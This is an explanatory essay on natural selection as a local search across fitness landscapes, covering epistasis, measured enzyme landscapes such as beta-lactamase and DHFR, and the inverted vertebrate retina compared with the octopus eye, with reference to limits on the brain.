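# Evolution as a Local Search and the Limits It Leaves in the Brain

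## How natural selection searches, and how it gets stuck

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common over generations. It has produced eyes, immune systems and brains from small accidental changes, without a plan. But each change had to be good enough for the animal that carried it at the time. A lineage can therefore improve for millions of years and still end with a design that an engineer would reject, if every route to the better design begins with a change for the worse. Biologists have disagreed for most of a century about how often this happens. The answer matters for understanding the human brain, because some of its limits may have arisen this way, while others may follow from the laws of physics and apply to any brain.

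### Mutation, selection and drift

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, either at all its genes or at the few under study. Each gene has a place on a chromosome, called a locus, and can come in several versions, called alleles. New alleles come from mutations, which are changes in the DNA that a parent passes on. Mutations occur whether or not the organism needs them, and most of those with a noticeable effect are harmful.

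Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a genotype or trait in a given environment. If the usual genotype has a fitness of 1.00 and a mutant genotype has 1.02, carriers of the mutant genotype leave 2 per cent more offspring on average. The difference, 0.02, is the selection coefficient, s.

Fitness is an expected value, so a fox with an excellent genotype can still be killed by a lorry. Such chance events contribute to genetic drift, which Charlesworth, in *Population Genetics*, defines as evolutionary change through random sampling in a finite population. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) gives the usual figures for its strength. A new mutation with an advantage s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading through the population, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100. Harmful alleles can also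 take over. They often do when Ns, the population size multiplied by the allele's disadvantage, is about 1 or less, and rarely do when Ns is large. A disadvantage of 0.001 therefore hardly holds an allele back in a population of a thousand, but in a population of a million selection almost always removes it.

### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the picture that biologists still use for this search. He made it for a congress in 1932 because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. Gavrilets, in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, counts Wright with Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane among the founders of population genetics.

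*Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) revisits Wright's original paper. Wright calculated that, even with the low estimates of his day for the number of genes, the possible combinations of alleles outnumbered the particles in the universe, so a species at any moment occupies a tiny fraction of them. He then asked how it could reach the rest. With five loci and two alleles at each, there are 32 combinations, and each differs from five others at one locus and from ten others at two. A fitness landscape maps every genotype to a height equal to its fitness and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. A local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, though fitter genotypes may exist further away.

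Selection moves a population across this map one mutation at a time. Each mutation appears in a single individual. If it raises fitness, its carriers tend to multiply, and with some luck they replace everyone else. The whole population then has the new genotype, and the next mutation has to improve on that one. If the mutation lowers fitness, its carriers dwindle, even if a second mutation would have turned it into a great improvement, because selection acts only on the fitness they have now. Biologists call a sequence of single mutations that each raise fitness an adaptive walk. Computer scientists would recognise it as hill climbing, a local search that compares the current position only with its neighbours and stops when none of them is higher.

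Wright wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but he saw that higher peaks may lie beyond valleys. He thought that alleles that do well in one combination would probably do badly in another, and *Wright's Adaptive Landscape* reports that he estimated there were 10<sup>800</sup> peaks.

### Two mutations that only work together

Four genotypes are enough to show how a population gets stuck. In this example, the organism has two loci, carries one copy of each gene, and does not exchange genes with others. The population starts at ab. The fitness values are invented.

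| Genotype | Fitness | Neighbours one mutation away |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | Ab (0.97), aB (0.98) |
| Ab | 0.97 | ab (1.00), AB (1.10) |
| aB | 0.98 | ab (1.00), AB (1.10) |
| AB | 1.10 | Ab (0.97), aB (0.98) |

The genotype AB is 10 per cent fitter than ab, but a population that gets there one mutation at a time must pass through Ab, which is 0.03 less fit than ab, or aB, which is 0.02 less fit. Either way, selection removes the mutant before the second mutation can occur. Both ab and AB are therefore local peaks, since each is fitter than the genotypes one mutation away. Both mutations could occur at once in the same individual, but if each occurs once in a hundred million births, the pair occurs once in 10<sup>16</sup>.

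The effects of the two mutations are not additive. Alone, A lowers fitness by 0.03 and B by 0.02, so adding the effects would give AB a fitness of 0.95, but its actual fitness is 0.15 higher. Interaction between mutations is called epistasis, and *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) classifies it by severity. In magnitude epistasis, the genetic background changes the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction. In sign epistasis, the background changes the direction, so the mutation helps on one background and harms on another. Here A is harmful beside b but raises fitness by 0.12 beside B, and B is harmful beside a but raises fitness by 0.13 beside A. Because each mutation reverses the direction of the other's effect, this is reciprocal sign epistasis.

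If the fitness of Ab in the table were 1.02 instead of 0.97, the sign epistasis would no longer be reciprocal. B would still be harmful on its own, so the order that starts with B would still fail, but the population could climb from ab to Ab to AB. A peak d mutations away can be approached in d! orders, or 120 when d is five. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) explains that fitness rises at every step in all of these orders if the landscape has no sign epistasis, and that sign epistasis blocks some of them.

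The same review cites a proof from 2011 that a landscape cannot have several peaks unless reciprocal sign epistasis occurs somewhere in it. The proof assumes that every mutation changes fitness. Ivankov and Zorin showed in 2026 that where neutral mutations exist, the pattern may appear only between composite mutations. However, a landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis can still have a single peak, and this matters more for real organisms, which have thousands of loci. If the example gains a third locus, with alleles c and C, the original four fitness values can hold when c is present, while abC has a fitness of 1.01, AbC 1.04 and ABC 1.08. The population can now gain C, then A, then B, and finally lose C to reach ABc at 1.10, with fitness rising at every step. This path takes four mutations instead of two, but it avoids the valley. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness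 landscapes* (2013) states more generally that no local test for reciprocal sign epistasis alone can establish that a landscape has more than one peak.

Ruggedness is the degree to which the effects of mutations on a landscape depart from simply adding up, and biologists often measure it by the number of peaks. According to *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026), landscapes with similar amounts of reciprocal sign epistasis can have substantially different numbers of peaks, because the number also depends on how the interactions are distributed across the loci.

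### Ways off a peak

Wright himself proposed drift as the way to escape a local peak. He imagined a species split into many small local groups. In some of them, chance would carry the population down from its peak and within reach of a higher one, selection would take it up the new slope, and migrants would spread the improvement. He later called this the shifting balance. With the numbers above, the smaller step down into the valley lowers fitness by 0.02, so Ns falls to 1 only in a group of about fifty. Pigliucci notes that after more than seventy years biologists still had not settled how likely the process is, and that fieldwork published in 2007 seemed to undermine one of its best-known examples, the blue and white flowers of a Mojave desert plant. Biologists have measured whole small landscapes for enzymes, and can now use them to study how often populations cross valleys by other means.

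A deeper objection is that Wright drew the landscape in two dimensions, with unlabeled axes, though he knew a true map would need about 9,000. In 1988, the year he died, he still saw no need to change the diagrams. Less than a decade later, Gavrilets used percolation theory, which physicists had developed to study connected paths through random media, to argue that landscapes with very many dimensions behave differently from two-dimensional ones. A peak that looks isolated in two dimensions may connect to other high ground through one of the thousands of dimensions the drawing leaves out, as ab did once C was available. Pigliucci comes close to recommending that biologists drop the metaphor.

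That seems too strong, at least for the question of whether a lineage can get stuck. Extra dimensions make a detour more likely, but they don't guarantee that the intermediate forms along it can survive. Gavrilets's argument does show that the existence of something better doesn't mean there must be a valley in between.

### The steps on offer

An adaptive walk also depends on which mutants arise and what else they change. Pleiotropy means that one gene or mutation affects several traits. A mutation that sharpens hearing and weakens the jaw spreads only if its net effect on fitness is positive. Pleiotropy can also change a trait that is not under selection. Gould and Lewontin mention an analysis of breeding experiments on mice in which selection on body size alone also changed brain size, with a slope of 0.35. On the usual logarithmic scales, this means that doubling body size increases brain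 size by about 27 per cent.

A developmental constraint is a bias or limit on the variants an embryo can produce, caused by the way it develops. The usual definition goes back to a 1985 review by John Maynard Smith and colleagues, who traced such biases to the structure, character, composition or dynamics of the developmental system. Pigliucci describes a clear case in mammalian molars. The three molars on each side form in order from front to back, and the size of each depends on a balance between molecules that activate growth and molecules that inhibit it. A change in that balance alters all three together, which limits the combinations of sizes they tend to have. A later study found that most of 35 living and extinct mammals fitted this model, but the horse and some species of bear and raccoon did not, which suggests that a developmental constraint is not absolute.

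Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, argues that biologists coined the term "developmental bias" to oppose the view that selection can do anything, and that it misdescribes the part development plays in evolution. He has a point, since an embryo that did not develop would yield no variants, and there is no unbiased supply of variants to compare the real one with. Still, the term is a useful name for the fact that some changes of form arise readily in a given lineage and others hardly ever do.

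### The tinkerer and the spandrel

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist Jacob (1977) described natural selection as far more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer starts from a plan, has materials and machines made for the job, and comes close to the best that the technology of the day allows. A tinkerer has no definite project and uses whatever is available, such as an old bicycle wheel to make a roulette wheel.

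He illustrated this with the lung, an example he took from the zoologist Ernst Mayr. Certain freshwater fish in stagnant pools began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so pouches formed, and over many generations the pouches grew into lungs. Each stage helped the fish that had it, so this was an adaptive walk. The comparison with tinkering also shows that the result depends on the starting point, since a lineage with a different gut might have had a different peak nearest to it. But it slightly overstates evolution's freedom, because a tinkerer can leave a machine in pieces while working on it, whereas a fish has to breathe throughout.

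Gene duplication loosens this restriction. Jacob explains that when an accident duplicates a gene, one copy can keep performing the original function while mutations accumulate more or less freely in the other, which occasionally gains a new use. Such duplications add to a lineage's evolvability, its capacity to produce heritable variants that selection can use.

Jacob's last example was the human brain. He said that a new cortex had been added on top of older emotional structures, rather like a jet engine on an old horse cart. The evidence for this picture is poor. Jacob relied on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's layered model of the brain, which most comparative neuroanatomists have since abandoned.

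Two years later, Gould and Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as the best possible. Their example was the spandrel, the tapering space left where a dome rests on rounded arches. The arches make spandrels unavoidable, but in St Mark's in Venice mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake when they divide an organism into traits and invent a purpose for each. If a trait looks poorly made, these biologists call it a trade-off, treating even a defect as part of the best overall design.

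One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds. A researcher placed a stuffed male near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The resident males attacked it less each time, and he concluded that males guard against adultery while it can still reduce the number of offspring they father. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might just have recognised the stuffed male. Nobody had tried the obvious control of showing it for the first time after laying. Other researchers repeated the work on a related species, found no such guarding, and then devised an adaptive story to cover both results.

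In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould later said that he had never meant to deny natural selection, only the idea that it accounts for everything in the form of organisms. Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, frames the dispute as whether a biologist should assume that a noticeable difference between bodies is a product of selection. It is as easy to say that a trait is an accident of history as to say that it must be good for something, and both claims need the same sort of test.

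### Three kinds of limit

When a part of an animal falls short of what an engineer can imagine, the cause may be a historical limit, a trade-off or a physical limit. In a historical limit, a better design is possible, but no sequence of acceptable small steps leads to it from the inherited one, as with ab in the two-locus example. Gould and Lewontin cite human posture, which is poor in some respects because so much of the body plan evolved for walking on four legs. In a trade-off, a trait cannot improve without a loss in something else that matters, as when thicker bone breaks less easily but weighs more. A physical limit is set by physics or geometry and applies to any system that does the job, however it was made. For example, diffraction stops an eye with a small pupil, or a camera with an aperture of the same size, from resolving very fine detail.

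Trade-offs often stem from physics, but they allow more variation than strict physical limits do. The best compromise depends on how scarce resources such as energy are, which differs between a hungry animal and a well-fed one, or between an animal and a machine on mains electricity.

To tell these limits apart, three questions can be put to any suspected flaw:

- Is there a better design? Someone has to specify it and show that it would do the whole job, including the parts that are easy to overlook.
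- What blocks the way to it? A good answer identifies the harmful intermediate, the variant that embryos do not produce, or the cost that cancels the gain.
- Has any other lineage or engineer reached it? One success proves that physics allows the design, though the design might not pay for an animal with other food and other enemies. Universal failure is weaker evidence, because related lineages may all have started on the wrong side of the same valley.

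The claim that human intelligence is near its maximum means different things depending on what limits the brain. If the limits are historical, the brain is at a local peak, and a mind with a different starting point could surpass it. If the main limits are trade-offs, a mind with more energy or space could also surpass it. Only physical limits set a ceiling, and they would also apply to a deliberately designed mind.

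Height on Wright's landscape represents reproductive success, and intelligence raises it only to the extent that it adds more surviving children than the demands of the brain take away. Pigliucci mentions a proposal to think of selection as the non-survival of the unfit, which would improve a trait only until it is good enough. Even on the ordinary view of selection, a brain could be at the highest fitness peak and still be much less intelligent than the best brain the same tissue could support.

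## Resistance enzymes: fitness landscapes that have been measured

Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic through a few mutations in a single enzyme. Biologists can make these mutations in the laboratory, in every combination, and measure how well bacteria with each combination cope with the drug. They can then find every sequence of mutations in which each step increases resistance. This is the most direct test of whether evolution gets stuck, though it covers only very small pieces of the genome.

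### Five mutations in every combination

Bacteria use the enzyme beta-lactamase to break down penicillin and related drugs. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in the enzyme's gene that together give strong resistance to one of these drugs, cefotaxime. They built all 32 combinations of the mutations and, as a stand-in for fitness, measured the lowest concentration of cefotaxime that stopped bacteria with each combination from growing.

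The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. On one of the likeliest paths, the concentration of cefotaxime needed to stop the bacteria rose from 0.088 micrograms per millilitre to 1.4, then 360, 2,100, 2,900 and 4,100. In each of the other 102 orders, at least one mutation gave no benefit or lowered resistance when it occurred. The mutation M182T, for example, brought no measurable gain on its own, but in an enzyme that already had the mutation G238S it raised the concentration from 1.4 to 32. This sign epistasis arises because G238S has more than one effect on the same molecule (pleiotropy). It makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime, but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T repairs that damage, which an enzyme without G238S doesn't have.

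However, this landscape has a single peak, so no population could get trapped below it. Each of the 31 other genotypes had at least one available mutation that increased resistance. Sign epistasis only restricted the order in which the mutations could accumulate. But Weinreich and colleagues chose these five mutations for their large joint effect, and five mutations picked at random might have been harder to combine.

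The count of 18 assumes that mutations occur one at a time and that each one raises resistance. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the same enzyme and found that 78 of the 120 orders are open if a step may leave resistance unchanged. If two mutations may occur at once, there are 450 possible paths, and resistance rises at every step in 147 of them. But populations would rarely take these extra paths. On Roy's simplest model of selection, two populations have a 7.8 per cent chance of taking the same path. The chance is still 7.4 per cent if a neutral mutation is a hundredth as likely to spread as a beneficial one, and it falls to 1.9 per cent only if the two are equally likely to spread.

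A landscape can also look impassable because researchers measured the wrong trait. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) describes a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original Covid virus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. The spike lets the virus enter cells by binding to a receptor on the cell, and the study measured how tightly it bound with each combination of mutations. The 15 mutations can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders, and none of those orders improved binding at every step. Omicron evolved anyway, and the study's explanation is that it spread by evading human immunity, which a binding test does not detect.

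### Every variant of nine nucleotides

A landscape of 32 genotypes leaves out almost all the mutations that could have occurred. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) set out to make all 262,144 possible versions of a stretch of nine nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The stretch encodes three neighbouring amino acids in the pocket where dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR) catalyses its reaction. The bacterium *E. coli* needs this enzyme to live, and the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks it. Papkou and colleagues grew the variants together in trimethoprim, in six parallel cultures, and calculated the fitness of 261,382 of them (99.7 per cent) from the change in each variant's share of the population.

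About 93 per cent of these variants had such low fitness that the enzyme apparently did not work, which left 18,029 working variants. Papkou and colleagues kept these and the broken variants that were one mutation away from a working one, because a rare mutation might repair them. They then took the largest connected piece of what remained, a sublandscape of 135,178 genotypes, of which 18,019 worked.

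The landscape had 514 peaks, and 408 of them were less fit than the wild type, the version of the enzyme normally found in *E. coli*. The 74 highest peaks, 14 per cent of the total, all had one of two similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the middle position, and gave at least a hundred times the wild type's resistance. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million adaptive walks from randomly chosen genotypes, and 76.5 per cent ended on one of these 74 peaks. In a more realistic simulation, where several mutants could compete within a population, the figure was 73.1 per cent.

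The walks did so well because the high peaks can be reached from many places. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of genotypes from which at least one uphill path leads to it. The median basin contained 28 genotypes for low peaks and 93,597 for high peaks. Longer paths were less likely to be open, meaning that fitness rises at every step. Among the shortest paths, 86 per cent were open from two mutations away, 21 per cent from five and 1 per cent from nine. But the number of possible paths grows very quickly with distance. An average genotype had about 1,200 open shortest paths to high peaks and about two to low peaks.

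The high peaks practically share one basin of 104,496 genotypes, or 77 per cent of the sublandscape. Since 76.5 per cent of the walks reached a high peak, nearly every walk that began in this basin must have succeeded, and nearly every failure must have begun outside it. Whether a population reached a high peak therefore depended almost entirely on where it started. In a further test of a thousand walks from each of a thousand genotypes, 209 genotypes never led to a high peak. Chance had more influence on which high peak a population reached, as walks from the same genotype ended on about 30 different high peaks on average.

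These starting points were not typical of living bacteria. About 87 per cent of the genotypes in the sublandscape have a broken enzyme, whereas a natural population starts with a working one. The wild type also already has aspartate at the middle position. The 76.5 per cent therefore describes the sublandscape as a whole, not how often real bacteria would succeed.

### The full landscape and five others

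In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) repeated the simulation and got almost the same result, 76.4 per cent. They then put the discarded genotypes back.

| | Sublandscape | Full landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Genotypes | 135,178 | 261,382 |
| Peaks | 514 | 4,055 |
| Highest 14 per cent of peaks | 74 | 567 |
| Walks that ended on them | 76.4% | 69.1% |

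The two percentages are hard to compare because "the highest 14 per cent" means 74 peaks in the sublandscape and 567 in the full landscape. Only 106 peaks in the sublandscape were fitter than the wild type, and the full landscape can add hardly any more, because almost all of its extra genotypes are non-functional. Most of the 567 peaks must therefore be less fit than the wild type. The 69 per cent figure is generous because it counts walks that ended on these less fit peaks as successes.

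Li and Zhang also ran the test on five other measured landscapes: a yeast gene for transfer RNA, a stretch of RNA that helps bacteria start making a protein, a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, and the Omicron spike. Across these five and the full DHFR landscape, the share of walks that reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 per cent, for the fluorescent protein, to 96.9 per cent. Most of these landscapes are based on measurements of binding, brightness or activity, which were assumed to be linked to reproductive success. Even so, the range is too wide to treat DHFR as typical.

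Papkou and colleagues had suggested that walks succeed because higher peaks have larger basins. Li and Zhang found that peak height and basin size were correlated in all six landscapes, but the correlation was strongest, at 0.97, in the fluorescent protein, where the fewest walks succeeded. If basins overlap, most walks that start in a high peak's huge basin can still end at other peaks.

### What the models predict

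Whether 76 per cent is surprising depends on what one expects. The simplest model gives every genotype a random fitness value, independent of its neighbours' values. Each of the nine nucleotides can change into three others, so a genotype has 27 neighbours, and it is a peak if its value is the highest of the 28. This has a chance of 1 in 28, which gives about 9,360 peaks among the 262,144 genotypes. In general, with L sites and a alleles at each, the chance is 1/((a − 1)L + 1). Pahujani and Krug point out that this formula largely settles an old dispute between Wright and Fisher. Fisher argued that peaks must be rare when there are many dimensions, since a peak has to be higher than its neighbours in every direction. Wright argued that there must be an enormous number of them. Both can be right, because as L grows, the proportion of genotypes that are peaks falls slowly while their total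 number rises rapidly.

Papkou and colleagues used this model to argue that their sublandscape was about as rugged as a random one. They divided the 18,029 working genotypes by 28 to get about 640 expected peaks, not far from the actual 514. Li and Zhang showed that the comparison was wrong, because a working genotype is more likely than a random one to be fitter than all its neighbours. Shuffling the fitness values of all the genotypes in the sublandscape gave an average of 5,913 peaks, and shuffling only those of the working genotypes gave 1,487. The real sublandscape was much smoother than either shuffled version, so the success of the walks is less remarkable than it first seemed.

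Two other models allow ruggedness to vary. In the NK model, each of N loci makes a random contribution to fitness that depends on its own allele and the alleles at K other loci. If K is 0, each locus contributes independently and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, a change at any locus redraws every contribution, which makes the landscape completely random. The Rough Mount Fuji model adds random noise to a smooth cone. The fitness of a genotype is −cd + η, where d is the number of mutations separating it from a reference genotype at the top of the cone, c is the steepness of the slope and η is a random number drawn separately for each genotype.

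In both models, walks failed more often on more rugged landscapes. In simulated landscapes with nine sites and four alleles at each, Li and Zhang found that the share of walks reaching the highest 14 per cent of peaks fell from 100 to 24.8 per cent as K rose from 0 to 8. In the Rough Mount Fuji model, it fell from 96.3 to 26.4 per cent as the random part grew. They also compared each measured landscape with Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of the same size and similar ruggedness. Walks on the measured landscapes generally did about as well or worse, so there is no sign here that evolution finds high peaks unusually easily.

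Across different landscape models, ruggedness is a poor guide to which uphill paths exist. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, the 2026 review by Srivastava, Bank, Krug and Das, explains this with the NK model, in which each locus interacts with K others. When K is small and the number of loci is very large, the landscape is not very rugged, but there are almost no uphill paths between distant genotypes. Because each locus interacts with so few others, two loci can show reciprocal sign epistasis whatever alleles the rest of the genome carries, and every path that has to change both must then go downhill at some point. In a completely random landscape, a change at any locus gives the genotype a new, independent fitness value, so no barrier extends across the whole landscape, and high peaks can usually be reached from distant genotypes of low fitness. On a Rough Mount Fuji landscape,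 any overall slope, however slight, makes the reference genotype accessible with high probability.

The fitness of the starting genotype matters too. Pahujani and Krug calculate its effect for a random landscape with fitness values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is l mutations away and its fitness is higher by β. A direct path has l − 1 intermediates. All of them must have fitness values between those of the start and the target, which has probability β<sup>l−1</sup>, and they must come in rising order, which has probability 1/(l − 1)!. Since there are l! direct paths, the expected number that rise all the way is lβ<sup>l−1</sup>. For a target ten mutations away, this is about 3.9 if β is 0.9, but only 0.02 if β is 0.5. On average, a very poor genotype therefore has more direct rising paths to the top than a mediocre one. If real landscapes are at all like this, tests that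 start from random genotypes overstate how many such paths are open to organisms that are already well adapted.

Even where a path exists, a population may not take it. In long random genotypes with four alleles per site, an average peak can be reached from 52.8 per cent of all genotypes. But in Li and Zhang's simulations of random landscapes, only about a quarter of the walks ended on the highest 14 per cent of peaks. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to measure outcomes directly. Their "navigational ruggedness" is 1 − Σpf, where p is the probability of ending on a given peak, f is that peak's fitness relative to the highest one, and the sum runs over all peaks. If 70 per cent of walks reach the top and the rest stop at a peak 40 per cent as high, the value is 1 − (0.7 + 0.12), or 0.18. It would be 0 if every walk reached the top. The measure can be calculated only if one already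 knows the landscape or can simulate walks on it.

Small samples of a landscape may also mislead because the way two mutations interact may depend on which other mutations are present. Baheti, Raj and Saini (2025), in *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape*, reanalysed the DHFR data and found that a mutation at a third site changed the type of interaction between two mutations in more than half of cases. The journal eLife published the work but judged the evidence inadequate, partly because the analysis did not allow for measurement noise. Noise could make an interaction appear to change when it hasn't, so the true proportion may be well below half.

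### A peak too far away to reach

All of this assumes that a population that can keep climbing will eventually reach a peak, which the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev questioned in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*. He described landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, on which every genotype has an uphill path to the peak with fewer steps than there are loci. But a population that takes whichever beneficial mutation arises will usually miss the short path, and its expected number of steps grows faster than any power of the number of loci. With two alleles per locus, such a walk must change the same loci back and forth many times. Sign epistasis makes this possible, since a change at one locus can make a discarded allele at another beneficial again. Kaznatcheev also proved that some NK landscapes with a K of only 2 have genotypes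 from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long.

Srivastava and colleagues quote an example from his later work in which the genotype has just 120 loci. Even if a new mutation swept through the population every second, the population would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Unlike a lineage stuck on a local peak, this one would keep improving, and small beneficial steps would connect it to the better design, but it would never get there.

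The reviewers warn against applying this to living things. Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, or exist there at all, and the models leave out most of what real populations do. Kaznatcheev's proofs concern the worst case, which can be extremely rare. But they show that the absence of a valley isn't enough to prove that evolution will find the best design.

### Ways across a valley

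The simulated walks of Li and Zhang never went downhill, but real populations sometimes can, and small ones may do so by drift, as Wright proposed. Large populations are less able to go downhill but better at picking the largest improvements. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study by Servajean and Bitbol, which found that the first peak a population reached was often highest when the population was of intermediate size.

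Large populations can also cross a fitness valley by stochastic tunnelling, in which a carrier of a harmful mutation acquires a second mutation before the first has spread through the population. Suppose the first mutation arises once in a hundred million births and lowers fitness by 2 per cent. Selection removes carriers while mutation supplies new ones, and the two balance when about one individual in two million carries it. A population of a hundred million bacteria then contains about fifty carriers at any time, and any of their offspring may acquire the second mutation. A population of ten thousand mammals would usually contain none. The effective population size of *E. coli* is over a hundred million, so tunnelling is much more plausible for its enzymes than for the anatomy of a large animal.

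Recombination, the shuffling of genes between individuals during sexual reproduction, speeds up the climb by bringing together beneficial mutations that arose in different individuals. But once the population is on a peak, recombination tends to hold it there. When a rare double mutant breeds with one of the majority, their offspring may inherit only one of the two mutations, and each is harmful without the other. Animals with large brains reproduce sexually, so this obstacle applies to them.

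The landscape also changes when the environment does. A genotype that was a peak may acquire an uphill neighbour, or the bottom of a valley may rise. For example, some of the amino acid changes found on the high DHFR peaks protect against a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, but others do not. Two populations that are equally fit in the ordinary drug could therefore differ in fitness if the drug changed. In one computer simulation, changing conditions helped populations escape from local peaks, particularly those that reproduced sexually.

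A population can often move through a fitness landscape without losing fitness, because many mutations leave the phenotype, the organism's observable form and function, unchanged. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that all produce the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. As a population drifts through such a network, it comes within one mutation of phenotypes that it could not have reached from where it began. Srivastava and colleagues describe a test by Greenbury and colleagues on three biologically realistic models, in which the fitness of each phenotype was random. Uphill or level paths to the fittest phenotype were still likely to exist because of how the genotypes were connected.

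But a neutral network can be so large that a population wanders in it and rarely finds a way out. This happened in a study of Biomorphs, computer-generated figures that grow by simple rules of development. Although paths to the target shapes were common when similar shapes had similar fitness, very few populations reached the targets. On average, 68 per cent of the walks stopped on a local peak and 32 per cent were still on a neutral plateau after a million steps. Biomorphs are crude, but they resemble the growth of a body more closely than nine nucleotides do.

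Extra dimensions can provide detours, as a third locus did in the two-locus example. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu and colleagues (2016) studied four sites in a protein where any of the 20 amino acids could occur. They found that detours through other amino acids could get around barriers on the direct paths. Detours mattered little in the DHFR sublandscape because so many direct paths were open. They also don't always help a population in the end. In Rough Mount Fuji simulations, adding alleles created more paths to the highest peak but even more to other peaks, so the proportion leading to the highest one fell.

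### From nine nucleotides to a brain

The DHFR experiment shows that a landscape with many poor peaks need not trap most of the populations that cross it. But nearly a quarter of the walks failed, even though Papkou and colleagues called the landscape easily navigable, and the starting points of those walks had almost entirely determined that outcome. The experiment therefore doesn't support the view that selection will find the best design if it has enough time.

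The study by Papkou and colleagues can't show how often organs get stuck. They acknowledge that they covered a small segment of one gene and that another segment might have behaved differently. They suggest that a less conserved gene would probably have more open paths, and that a group of more interdependent amino acids would have fewer. A "peak" in their data is also a peak only with respect to those nine nucleotides, and a mutation elsewhere in the genome might lead off it.

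A mutation that affects the brain acts through development, often changes other parts of the body, and must bring a benefit that outweighs the energy it uses. The population it arises in is usually small and reproduces sexually, which makes tunnelling less likely. But far more loci can vary than in the DHFR experiment, so there may be many more detours and neutral paths. Li and Zhang say it is unclear whether their own results apply to landscapes of realistic size. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, and the proportion of successful walks in an enzyme can't be used to estimate the proportion in a brain.

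Papkou and colleagues could make nearly every neighbour of every DHFR genotype and see which ones failed. No one can do this for an eye or a cortex, so biologists have to use anatomy and comparisons with other lineages to answer the three questions about a suspected flaw in either.

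## The inverted vertebrate retina

The retina is the thin sheet of tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. In vertebrates it seems to be backwards, because the cells that detect light lie behind the neurons that process their signals, and point away from the light. Many biologists cite it as the standard example of a flaw that natural selection could not correct, while others reply that it is a good design. Both sides can be partly right, because the dispute combines three separate claims: that the arrangement is an accident of history, that it works badly, and that the opposite arrangement would work better overall.

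### How light reaches the photoreceptors

The cornea and lens of the human eye focus light onto the retina. The light first crosses the axons (output fibres) of the ganglion cells, which run over the retina's inner surface. It then passes through the ganglion cells and the layers of amacrine, bipolar and horizontal cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, which are the rods for dim light and the cones for daylight and colour. The light-catching end of each photoreceptor points away from the lens. A dark layer called the retinal pigment epithelium lies behind the photoreceptors, followed by the choroid, which is full of blood vessels.

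The signals travel back towards the lens. Photoreceptors pass them to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, while horizontal and amacrine cells modify them. *Building Blocks of Temporal Filters in Retinal Synapses* reports about ten types of bipolar cell, more than 20 types of ganglion cell and more than 30 classes of amacrine cell. These cells form circuits that detect features such as the direction in which an object is moving, so the retina does much of the image analysis before any signal leaves the eye.

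The ganglion cells' axons begin on the inner side of the retina, so they have to pass through it to reach the brain. In a human eye, about a million axons meet at one place and leave as the optic nerve. That place has no photoreceptors, so each eye has a blind spot about 5 degrees wide, ten times the apparent width of the full moon. It lies about 15 degrees from the centre of gaze, on the side nearer the ear. People rarely notice it, because the two eyes' blind spots cover different parts of the scene, and the brain fills in the gap when one eye is shut.

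### The octopus and the squid

Octopuses and squid, which are cephalopod molluscs, also have single-chambered eyes with a lens. They evolved these eyes independently, since the last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no image-forming eye. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (Hanke and Kelber, 2020) describes a retina whose photoreceptors point towards the light. An axon leaves the back of each photoreceptor, and the axons pass through many holes in the wall of the eye in bundles of about 20. Light therefore reaches the photoreceptors without passing through layers of neurons, and the eye has no blind spot.

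However, the octopus retina also does much less processing. It consists mainly of photoreceptors, and most of the processing takes place in the optic lobes, two large parts of the brain behind the eyes. In *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) classified a squid's cells by their active genes. They found only four types of cell in the retina but 26 major populations in the optic lobe, 22 of them neuronal. A century earlier, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had called the outer part of the lobe the "deep retina" because it resembles the inner retina of a vertebrate. Squid seem to have similar machinery to ours, but behind the eye instead of inside it.

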